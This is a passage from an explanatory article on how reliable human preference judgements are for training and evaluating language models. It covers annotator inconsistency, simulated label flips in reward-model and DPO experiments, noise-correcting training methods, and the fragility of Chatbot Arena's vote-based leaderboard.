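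The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers and the dataset records the first click. However, Wu reports that participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Unstable choices could explain this, but so could pairs of similar quality or different tastes.

The results are more worrying for anyone who collects written reasons. One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. The next page showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for its specific and accurate information. People who justify a choice after making it may be describing whatever is on the screen, so a plausible reason is weak evidence that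 they considered the label.

### Repeating the question

The test–retest study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to measuring how stable people's judgements of chatbot answers are. Participants supplied questions they had previously asked ChatGPT and compared two new answers to each, one of which drew on facts about their lives. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

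| First judgement | Same answer preferred after three days |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Participants failed to repeat about a third of their preferences, even though the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they can't have misunderstood what the user wanted.

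Because the sample is small, the overall rate has a margin of error of about 11 points, or more if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a margin of about 22 points, so this study alone doesn't establish that strong preferences are more stable.

A match rate of 68% is also further from guessing than it looks. The scale included a tie, and participants used it for 18% of judgements in the full study. Someone who answered at random the second time, with ties at that rate, would pick the same side only 41% of the time. And if a person prefers answer A on 80% of occasions and B on the other 20%, two occasions will match with probability

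0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A rate of 68% could therefore come from people who have fairly clear leanings and follow them four times in five, or equally from a mixture of firm preferences and coin tosses. Separating these possibilities requires asking the same question many times, because asking it twice yields only a match or a mismatch.

The researchers responded by leaving slight preferences out of their tests. Their reward model then predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices correctly, which is about how often participants repeated their strong preferences. That accuracy applies only to strong preferences, which made up well under half of the judgements collected.

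### Ten sessions of the same moral choice

In the larger test–retest studies, participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two experiments, with 30 and 82 people, in as many as ten sessions over two weeks. Participants saw short profiles of two fictional patients, with details such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order.

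The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they chose most often. In the second experiment, each recurring comparison appeared twice per session, up to 20 times in total.

| Comparison | Share of all choices for the more popular patient | Average stability within one person |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial comparisons | 99.2 to 99.7% | 99.0 to 99.6% |
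| Controversial comparison 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial comparison 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial comparison 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The second controversial comparison divided the group almost evenly, but individuals made their usual choice 86% of the time. If everyone had chosen at random, that figure would have averaged about 59% over 20 occasions, because chance alone gives one side a small lead. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who held different views fairly steadily. A single round of labels would have shown the same even split whether people held steady views or chose at random. The HelpSteer2 and MultiPref analysis lacked this evidence when it attributed most disagreement to taste.

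Accidental clicks explain little of the remaining instability. After each choice, participants had to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They took longer over controversial comparisons and changed their minds more often when they found a decision difficult.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. A person who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time would match their own earlier answer 68% of the time, the same rate as in the chatbot study.

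These figures somewhat overstate the participants' consistency. With only six to ten repetitions of each comparison, someone choosing at random would appear 62 to 66% stable, so a score of 80% is less than halfway from guessing to perfect consistency. The sample may also be unusually conscientious, because only a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks stayed for three sessions.

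Kidney profiles are shorter and more uniform than chatbot answers, and people may take a choice about a patient's life more seriously than a choice between two explanations of a tenancy dispute. The rates therefore can't simply be applied to chatbot evaluations. Repeating questions is still useful there, because it can show how much of a divided vote comes from people who are themselves undecided.

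### Noise or a change of mind

A person who answers differently the second time may have reconsidered their first answer. Keswani and colleagues tested for this by fitting a simple model to each person's 60 choices in each session and comparing the feature weights between sessions.

About half of the participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices are the better guide. Or they may have grown tired and started looking only at, say, years of life gained, in which case their earlier choices are better. The other half used many features throughout. Most of this half gave unstable answers and changed how much weight they gave each feature from session to session. They responded faster than those in the same half who kept their weights steady, which may mean they thought less carefully.

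Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise, because it rises with the difficulty of the choice, the number of features a person uses and the time they take. The link with difficulty is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Bradley–Terry model, which treats choices as partly random, also predicts more switching when two options are nearly equal.

The instability limited what a model could learn. When the researchers trained a separate preference model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their weights than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, models trained on one session usually became less accurate as participants made more choices afterwards. Random slips alone would have left the error rate level, so at least some of these people were drifting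 away from the preferences they first expressed.

The choices alone don't show whether that drift came from reflection, in which case an evaluator should trust the later answers, or from fatigue, in which case the evaluator should trust the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. Wu's participants readily explained choices they hadn't made, so it would be safer to ask for the reasons before showing people that their answers had changed.

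## What wrong labels do to reward models and to the tests of them

When annotators contradict themselves, at least some of their labels are wrong by their own standards. Wu, who ran the experiment with swapped choices, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by deliberately adding them to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" answers in 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models on each version, and tested them all on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

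The test accuracy of the smaller reward model, DeBERTa, fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were wrong. Its margin, the average amount by which it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one, shrank much faster and had halved by the time 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the margin halved at 33%. Wu concludes that wrong labels weaken the reward signal while barely changing the results of the standard test.

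### Why margins shrink before accuracy falls

Random flips pull the recorded preference between any two answers towards 50–50, just as they do a win rate. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a score difference of 1. If 20% of the labels are flipped, A wins only 64% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted difference falls to 0.57. But A still scores higher than B, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, and pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

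By the same arithmetic, a margin should halve at a flip rate of 25% for a close pair, and at about 15% for a pair that 95% of annotators would decide the same way. DeBERTa's 16% is within that range. Gemma's 33% is too high for a model whose scores match the recorded choices, so either its scores were poorly calibrated or the curve Wu fitted through five flip rates misplaces the halfway point.

A smaller margin doesn't make a reward model worse. A model trained on less reliable labels should be less confident, and in experiments by Shen and colleagues, this lower confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely. When they flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

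Smaller margins make no difference to best-of-n, but reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores. Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original language model. The ideal trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / β)

Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer can undo it by halving β.

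Random flips do lower accuracy, but less directly. When a share e of labels is flipped, each label carries about (1 − 2e)² as much information, at least for close pairs, so the effect is like training on a smaller dataset. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that doubling their data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points. Their data were summaries, so that figure gives only a rough prediction for HH-RLHF, but the prediction is fairly close to Wu's results for DeBERTa.

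| Labels flipped | Equivalent share of the data | Predicted fall in accuracy | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 36% | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 16% | 2.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 50% | none | down to guessing | 17.4 points, down to guessing |

With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the corrupted model disagreed with the clean one on 11.3% of test pairs. It must have got about 6% of pairs wrong that the clean model got right, and about 5% right that the clean model got wrong. Two clean models trained from different random starts would also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels caused only part of the 11.3%.

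### The best-of-64 test

Wu then checked whether the corrupted reward models chose worse answers. A language model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a clean reward model scored the selected answers. Selection by a clean reward model raised that score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50%. Yet at every level of corruption, the score a reward model gave its own selection rose steadily with the number of answers available.

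Those rising scores follow from the method. The highest of 64 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the numbers measure. A reward model that scored answers at random would produce the same upward curve, so the curve is not evidence of improvement.

The failure at 50% is also unavoidable, because flipping half the labels at random leaves no information about which answer is better. It would be noticed, since accuracy falls by 17.4 points. Wu's abstract reports the unchanged accuracy and the useless selection together, but they occur at different levels of corruption. The case for hidden damage depends on corruption levels of 10 to 30%, where selection gets worse and accuracy falls by 1 to 5 points.

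Even there, the test measures agreement with the clean model more than quality. The clean model learned from the same HH-RLHF labels, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with those annotators only about 63% of the time. Wu takes this to imply that 10 to 15% of the labels were already wrong, while the random-error formula gives a figure nearer 25%. The clean model also tends to score longer answers slightly higher. If a corrupted model lost this bias and chose better answers as a result, its test score would fall.

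### Two more noise tests

Shen and colleagues found in 2024 that flipping labels hardly affected reward models until the rate reached 30 to 40%. At 30%, across four datasets and four base models, accuracy was still 79 to 95% of its peak. But guessing, which is right 50% of the time, already achieves a large share of the peak. The 79% comes from Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF. If that model's peak accuracy was 70%, guessing would achieve 71% of the peak, and flipping 30% of the labels cut the model's accuracy to about 55%, removing three quarters of its lead over guessing.

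In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the HelpSteer2 data, with preferences on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some labels with random ones instead of flipping them. A random label falls on the wrong side of the scale three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of them. They tested the resulting reward models on *RewardBench* and on RM-Bench, which measures whether reward models detect subtle differences in content and are unaffected by differences in style.

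| Labels replaced | Labels reversed (approximate) | *RewardBench* | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

RM-Bench seems more tolerant of noise partly because the model trained on clean labels scored only 15 points above guessing, so its score had less room to fall. Chance variation between training runs also affects the figures. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the model with 75% of its labels replaced scored 72%, ten points higher than the model with 50% replaced.

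Shifting every label one step up or down the scale, by contrast, left the *RewardBench* score at 84.6%. Afsharrad and colleagues credit their training method, which learns from the data how large a score difference each step represents. However, a one-step shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it, so the labels kept most of the information about which answer won.

They also report that their method made a reward model's mistakes 87% less severe than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's, as measured by the average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs, which fell from 3.83 to 0.50. This comparison has the same problem as Wu's margins, because a model that uses a narrower range of scores will have smaller gaps whether it ranks a pair correctly or wrongly. The better evidence for their method is that it ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for the ordinary model.

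The choice of base model can change a reward model's score by more than replacing three quarters of the labels did. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025), two language models of about 7 billion parameters, trained on the same HelpSteer2 preferences, scored 54.5% and 76.1% on *RewardBench*.

### When errors depend on the pair

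Randomly flipped labels weaken all the preferences a reward model learns by similar amounts. Errors that are more common on some pairs than on others change the relative strength of those preferences, which can reverse the model's ranking of two answers.

Suppose getting the facts right is worth 1 point in an annotator's true preferences and a longer answer is worth 0.5. A short, correct answer should then beat a long, incorrect one by half a point. But length is easier to judge than accuracy, so suppose annotators err on 5% of the pairs that differ only in length and on 40% of those that differ only in accuracy. A reward model trained on their labels gives 0.45 points for length and 0.19 for accuracy, so it scores the long, incorrect answer higher, even though annotators were right more often than wrong on both kinds of pair.

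Wu also tested errors that depended on the pair, flipping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins in one version and the 30% with the largest in another. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and DeBERTa then disagreed with the clean model on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, with 23% disagreement. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. If that is right, it is alarming, because annotators are also least consistent on close pairs.

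Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors on close pairs should do less harm than errors on clear ones, contrary to Wu's result. If 52% of annotators prefer answer A, reversing every label on the pair lowers that to 48%, which hardly changes the data. If 95% prefer A, reversal lowers it to 5%. Close pairs don't have extra influence on training either, because reversing a label changes its push on the score difference by the same amount for every pair. The push from a label for A and the opposing push from a label for B always add up to 1. Stiennon and colleagues also found that labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones. Wu's result may depend on how the margins used to sort the pairs were calculated, and it needs repeating before anyone concludes that errors on close pairs do the most harm.

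### Wrong labels in the tests

Errors in the test labels lower a good reward model's measured accuracy. These errors are hard to find because a wrong label and a mistake by the reward model both appear as a disagreement between the model and the label.

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used a committee of eight reward models that had done well on *RewardBench* to look for errors in HH-RLHF. All eight agreed with the human label on 37% of pairs. On 19% only one to three agreed, and on 7% none did. In one pair where none agreed, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original annotator preferred an answer that suggested talking with the dog and letting it explain what it needs over one that suggested a large bed, a pillow and toys.

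Few of the disputed labels are such obvious mistakes. Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 of the pairs again, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad", and then looked for the causes of disagreement. They attributed 64% of the pairs where all eight reward models and most of the new annotators contradicted the original label to mislabelling. In groups of pairs where the new annotators often disagreed with one another, they attributed only 2% to mislabelling and 94% to subjective questions or to different criteria and thresholds. The committee's 26% rate of disagreement with the labels is therefore not an error rate.

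Another common problem was that both answers were bad. For example, both might give a workable way to cheat in an exam. The original annotators had no way to reject both answers, so their choice is weak evidence of harmlessness.

Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the dataset, flipping the labels that the whole committee rejected and removing the harmlessness pairs with low agreement. A language model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the data, so most of the 11-point gain could come from changing the test. If the original model usually agreed with the committee, flipping 7% of the test labels would by itself raise its accuracy by up to 7 points, and removing a further 8% of pairs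 would raise it again.

A committee also can't detect mistakes that its members share. Many reward models learn from the same few datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, until people inspected the data by hand. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Reward models trained on the faulty version could have agreed in preferring answers that the dataset's own AI rater had scored lower.

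The labels in *RewardBench* did well in a stricter check. Ahrabian and colleagues took 50 of the items that their ten best reward models most often got wrong, where labelling errors should be easiest to find. Three doctoral students in natural language processing judged each item again, and agreement was 98%. With only 50 items, the true error rate on such items could still be up to about 10%. But if a leading reward model scores 95% and a tenth of its apparent mistakes are due to wrong labels, correcting them would raise its score by only half a point.

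### From test scores to trained models

A test can have nearly perfect labels and still poorly predict how good a developer's final language model will be. The best evidence that test scores can mislead comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The language model acts as its own reward model, and its score for an answer depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Developers can therefore measure both how accurately the same model ranks answers and how well it writes them.

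Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested DPO and several variants on a small model, Pythia-1B. One of their datasets was HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected answers come from clearly different sources. They flipped 10% of the training labels and had an LLM judge compare the trained model's answers with those it wrote before preference training.

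| Training method | Accuracy on clean pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| DPO | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| cDPO | 93.2% | 57.0% |
| ROPO | 93.3% | 81.2% |

The four models ranked answers almost equally well, but two wrote worse answers than before training and one wrote much better ones. With clean labels, plain DPO had an accuracy of 98.9% and a win rate of 87%. Flipping a tenth of the labels lowered its accuracy by 5 points and its win rate by 53 points.

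On UltraFeedback, accuracy was misleading in the other direction. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered plain DPO's accuracy from 68.2% to 51.9%, close to guessing, but its win rate fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%. In both cases, the accuracy test used answers written by other models or people. A model that writes badly can still rank those answers correctly because their sources are easy to tell apart.

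In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a much closer link when they used separate reward models. They trained six on noisy versions of the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, one with ordinary training and five with different methods of correcting for errors. They then used each model in reinforcement learning. R² is the share of variation in clean test labels that a reward model's scores explain.

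| Reward model | R² on clean labels | Safety score of the trained Qwen3-8B on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.652 | 0.665 |
| FasTEN | 0.733 | 0.689 |
| NDX | 0.757 | 0.705 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.769 | 0.727 |
| TrainRef | 0.771 | 0.749 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 0.794 |

The better reward model always produced the safer language model. This was also true on two other safety tests and with a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

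These reward models were unusually easy to compare because they started from the same base model, learned from the same data and differed only in how they handled errors. The reward-model test and the final tests were also both about safety. In *RewardBench 2*, which covers a wider range of models, Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores closely tracked best-of-n results but predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably. A high-scoring reward model could do badly in reinforcement learning if it came from a different model family than the language model being trained. Test accuracy is most useful for choosing between versions of one reward model, and it is weak evidence of how a reward model will do with a different training method or language model.

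### Training that corrects for errors

Several methods try to undo labelling errors during training. Most apply the random-error formula for win rates to a single pair. If p is the true chance that an annotator prefers answer A, and ε is the chance of a flip, the recorded label favours A with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). A developer who knows ε can solve for p. But replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε gives the same probability. For example, if 80% of people prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped, the data look the same as if 20% prefer A and 90% are flipped. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the labels alone, so every correction method needs a further assumption.

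Xu and colleagues' method assumes that label flips depend on visible features of a pair, such as the answers' length and how predictable their wording is. It estimates ε for each pair from those features while training the language model. When they flipped 40% of the labels in HH Golden, their method had a win rate of 78.6%, against 54.1% for the next best. With Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the figures were 68.5% and 56.1%.

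Xu and colleagues decided which labels to flip using the same type of formula as their method, so the simulated errors suited it, and the estimated flip rates had a correlation of 0.935 with the true ones. When they flipped no labels, the gains almost vanished. The win rate was 88.7% on HH Golden, compared with 87.0% for plain DPO, and 66.9% on UltraFeedback, compared with 67.0%. Real datasets contain errors too, so either these two had few that the method could find, or their errors don't follow the assumed pattern. The proof that the estimated flip rates converge on the true ones also assumes that the model already knows the true preferences.

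In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues use labels from several annotators per item to estimate how reliable each annotator is and infer the most likely true label. Their method gives more weight to items on which annotators agree, and they report better results than standard methods. The method assumes that agreement indicates reliability, which holds when disagreement comes from careless clicking but fails when some annotators consistently hold a minority view, because the method doesn't distinguish them from careless ones.

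*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, addresses errors that annotators share. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a person can probably judge a given answer, and reports that the resulting preference models put more weight on qualities such as factual accuracy. In the example with length and accuracy, this would mean building a 40% error rate for labels about facts into the model. The method requires the developer to know in advance where annotators lack knowledge.

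Pan and colleagues instead assume that the developer has a small set of correct labels, 5% of the training data in their main tests. CleanRM works with labels that mark a single answer as good or bad. It estimates two error rates for each answer, one for good answers marked bad and one for bad answers marked good, by making the corrected labels resemble the clean ones on similar answers. It then adjusts the loss. If both error rates are 20%, the loss for an answer marked good becomes

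(0.8 × loss if good − 0.2 × loss if bad) / 0.6

and the formula for an answer marked bad is the mirror image. For an answer that is truly good, the label is right 80% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, and the average of the two adjusted losses is exactly the loss from a correct label. The price is greater sensitivity to chance. The divisor is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so at 45% each it is 0.1, and a single label can have ten times its usual influence or more.

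With simulated errors, CleanRM raised R² from 0.652 to 0.803 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 0.383 to 0.483 on UltraFeedback. The best rival methods reached 0.771 and 0.470. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer2, CleanRM raised R² from −0.19 to 0.34. A negative R² is worse than predicting the average every time. Using one error rate for all answers gave an R² of only 0.10 on HelpSteer, so when error rates vary, the correction depends heavily on estimating a separate rate for each answer.

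The "clean" labels in these tests were the datasets' original ratings, so CleanRM succeeded at recovering those ratings from artificially corrupted labels. The tests don't show whether the ratings were right, or whether a single right answer existed. Pan and colleagues illustrate their idea of noise with two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy and reassurance. They treat practical help as the true preference, so an annotator who prefers reassurance counts as a source of error.

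## Chatbot Arena and its vote-based leaderboard

To measure errors in preference labels, the developers of CleanRM first had to decide which preferences were correct. Arena leaves that decision to its voters. Anyone can type a prompt on its website, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer or a tie. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later took the name LMArena, became a company in 2025, and is now called Arena. By June 2026, it had more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

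The voters have an advantage over hired annotators because they wrote the prompts and know what they wanted. But normally only one person judges each pair of answers, and only once, so we can't tell from the votes how consistent each voter is.

### From votes to points

Arena's Bradley–Terry scores use the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

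A leaderboard from September 2026 included scores of 1507, 1505 and 1492. By this formula, the model with 1507 points should beat the one with 1505 in 50.3% of contests and the one with 1492 in about 52%. With only direct contests between the first two models as evidence, it would take about 116,000 contests without ties to reduce the margin of error to the size of the 2-point lead. For the 15-point lead, it would take about 2,100.

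*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) prints a slightly different conversion, which would put the two win rates at 50.1% and 50.9%. Arena's own figures fit the chess scale better. The documentation for LMArena's scoring software, *Arena-Rank*, includes a worked example with scores and confidence intervals from about 140,000 votes. On the paper's scale, intervals that narrow would require the top ten models to have made roughly 410,000 appearances in total, ignoring ties, but 140,000 two-model contests allow only 280,000. On the chess scale, about 78,000 appearances would be enough.

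In the data that Huang and colleagues studied, a tie counted as half a win for each model. Suppose model A wins 33 of 100 contests, model B wins 27, and 40 are ties. A scores 53% and leads by 21 rating points. If Arena dropped the ties instead, A would score 55% and lead by 35 rating points. Both methods put the model with more wins ahead, but dropping ties makes its lead larger. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) also describes a comparison of four ranking methods, which could produce different results from the same votes.

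Some models also appear in more contests than others, so Arena weights contests differently to try to keep a model's score from depending on how often the site showed it.

### Which ranks can be told apart

Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread" beside each model's place. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this one. Applying that rule to the ten models in the worked example gives these spreads for five of them:

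| Model | Score | 95% interval | Place | Rank spread within the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 3 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 4 | 2–9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 1074 | 1067–1082 | 7 | 3–10 |

Only the first place is secure. o3 is in fourth place, but its score is compatible with anything from second to ninth.

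Arena uses a cautious rule that treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The March preview and DeepSeek-R1 are therefore tied, even though their scores differ by 23 points and the margin of error on that difference is about 17 if the two scores are independent. A reader comparing two particular models should look at the difference between their scores, since rank spreads are better suited to showing where one model stands in the whole list.

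The intervals allow for the luck of which votes came in, but not for a shared preference that has little to do with quality.

### The correction for style

Arena does try to remove one kind of shared preference. For its style-controlled leaderboards, LMArena uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that takes account of features of the answers. In simplified form, with length as the only feature, it works like this:

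log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + b × (how much longer A's answer is)

The scores and b are estimated together. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, b is positive. A wordy model then no longer gets full credit for wins that the length of its answers would predict, and the score of a model that wins with short answers rises.

The correction works only for features that someone has thought to measure, and it can remove too much. A longer answer may win because it contains the one step the user needed, and the votes don't show whether the extra length was useful or padding. A style-controlled score therefore estimates what voters would choose if the answers had the same style, which isn't necessarily a fairer measure of helpfulness.

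Voters may not notice an error that is stated confidently, so accuracy needs a separate correction. In July 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes. The same month, it began publishing automated scores for models that do not yet have enough human votes.

### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues asked whether removing a tiny share of the votes would change a leaderboard's top places. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would make two models swap places.

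Trying every set of votes is impossible in practice. Their Chatbot Arena dataset has 57,477 votes, which form 1.65 billion possible pairs alone. They instead used a statistical shortcut called an influence approximation. Each vote starts with a weight of 1, and the method estimates how much the gap between two models would change if that vote's weight were reduced slightly. It then scales up this estimate to approximate removing the vote entirely, and adds up the effects of several votes as though they were independent.

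The estimated effect of removing a vote depends largely on how surprising the result was. If a leading model has a 90% chance of beating a weak one, a win exceeds expectations by 0.1 and a loss falls short by 0.9. Removing a loss would therefore move the leader's score about nine times as far as removing a win.

The researchers found the most influential votes, removed them, and refitted all the scores, so every reversal they report does occur when those votes are removed. The method can still miss some reversals, because a group of votes may matter together even when no single vote stands out. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

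Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough to change which model ranked first. Removing three swapped the fifth and sixth models, and removing one swapped the tenth and eleventh. Third place was more stable, since changing it required removing 29 votes.

| Data | Who or what decided each result | Removals that changed first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
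| NBA basketball | The game | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | The match | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

### The two votes

Both votes were losses by a version of GPT-4 to a much weaker model. The paper contradicts itself about which version was in first place before the votes were removed. Removing a model's losses can only help it, and the losing answers printed in the appendix came from GPT-4-0125-preview, so that model must have risen from second to first, overtaking GPT-4-1106-preview.

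In one contest, a user asked how to make Python classes that others could install with pip, Python's standard package installer. GPT-4 wrote a long guide with code, commands and optional instructions for publishing the package. Vicuna-13b gave a shorter outline that broke off mid-sentence, and the user voted for Vicuna. The main text ranks Vicuna 43rd, though an appendix ranks it 22nd.

In the other contest, a computer science student wanted creative, challenging C++ projects for a CV. GPT-4 suggested a memory allocator, a compiler and a physics engine. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, won the vote by suggesting chatbots, image recognition and fraud detection, although little in its answer was specific to C++.

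Huang and colleagues showed both pairs to GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer each time. They describe the two votes as possible outliers. Neither user left a reason, and either vote could be a slip or sincere. The first user may have wanted the short version, and the student may have thought that AI projects would impress employers.

These two votes also shouldn't be treated as unusually damaging, since removing two other losses to similarly ranked models could have had the same effect. The method selects votes whose results are surprising given the models' scores, without using the answers themselves. A leader's loss to a weak model is among the most surprising results possible, so the selected votes will nearly always look odd. Even if every voter were careful, a model with a 95% chance of winning would lose one contest in 20.

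### Close contests and inconsistent voters

The top two models were almost exactly tied on the full set of votes. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials, and the leader changed in 23 of them. Removing a random 1% typically shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error, so the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors for the order to reverse that often. The usual minimum for calling a difference real is about 2 standard errors. Based on these votes alone, there was about a 53% chance that voters in general preferred the leader.

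A small number of votes can overturn a very narrow lead, however consistent the voters are. If 1,000 people with firm opinions choose between two models and split 501 to 499, removing three votes for the winner reverses the result.

The basketball data support this explanation. The score determines who wins each game, so the ranking doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, yet 17 games out of nearly 110,000 were enough to change the top team. Luck adds some noise to the results, but none of the noise comes from inconsistent annotators. Near-ties at the top can therefore explain much of Chatbot Arena's fragility without any inconsistency in the voting.

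Another test by Huang and colleagues supports this. When they excluded every contest involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. When they excluded the second to fifth models, it took 63.

Inconsistent voting may still have contributed to the near-tie, since random errors narrow the gaps between models. The vote-dropping test can't show whether errors narrowed the gap or the two models really are equally good. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same answers again, or at least have several people judge each pair.

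The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written multi-turn questions, looks far more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is probably because of its questions and its expert annotators, most of them graduate students. They may be right, but MT-bench also has only six models. Chatbot Arena has more than 40, so each model is involved in a much smaller share of the votes, and a smaller percentage of them is enough to change its rank. That explains only part of the difference. A wider gap between the top two models could explain much of the rest, as it probably does for the tennis players, whose ranking was about as robust. To isolate the effect of expertise, experts and ordinary users would have to judge the same models' answers to the same questions.

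Confidence intervals offer partial protection. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test on rankings that let models with overlapping intervals share a place, they had to remove 29 votes from Chatbot Arena, still only 0.05%, to change the group in first place. But a model near the group's cutoff will always be easy to move across it, so this result too may reflect where the cutoff falls more than the votes themselves.

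Harder prompts may separate models better. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added an "Expert" category in November 2025, based on the 5.5% of prompts that demand the most reasoning and specificity, and found sharper differences between models. But with only 5.5% of the votes, confidence intervals are about four times as wide, so gaps between models must be about four times as large to be equally clear.

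### Careless votes

The vote-dropping test does not change the votes that remain. In a 2025 case study that Huang and colleagues describe, Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal tested the effect of bad votes more directly by replacing 10% of the votes with random ones. This moved two models by up to five places.

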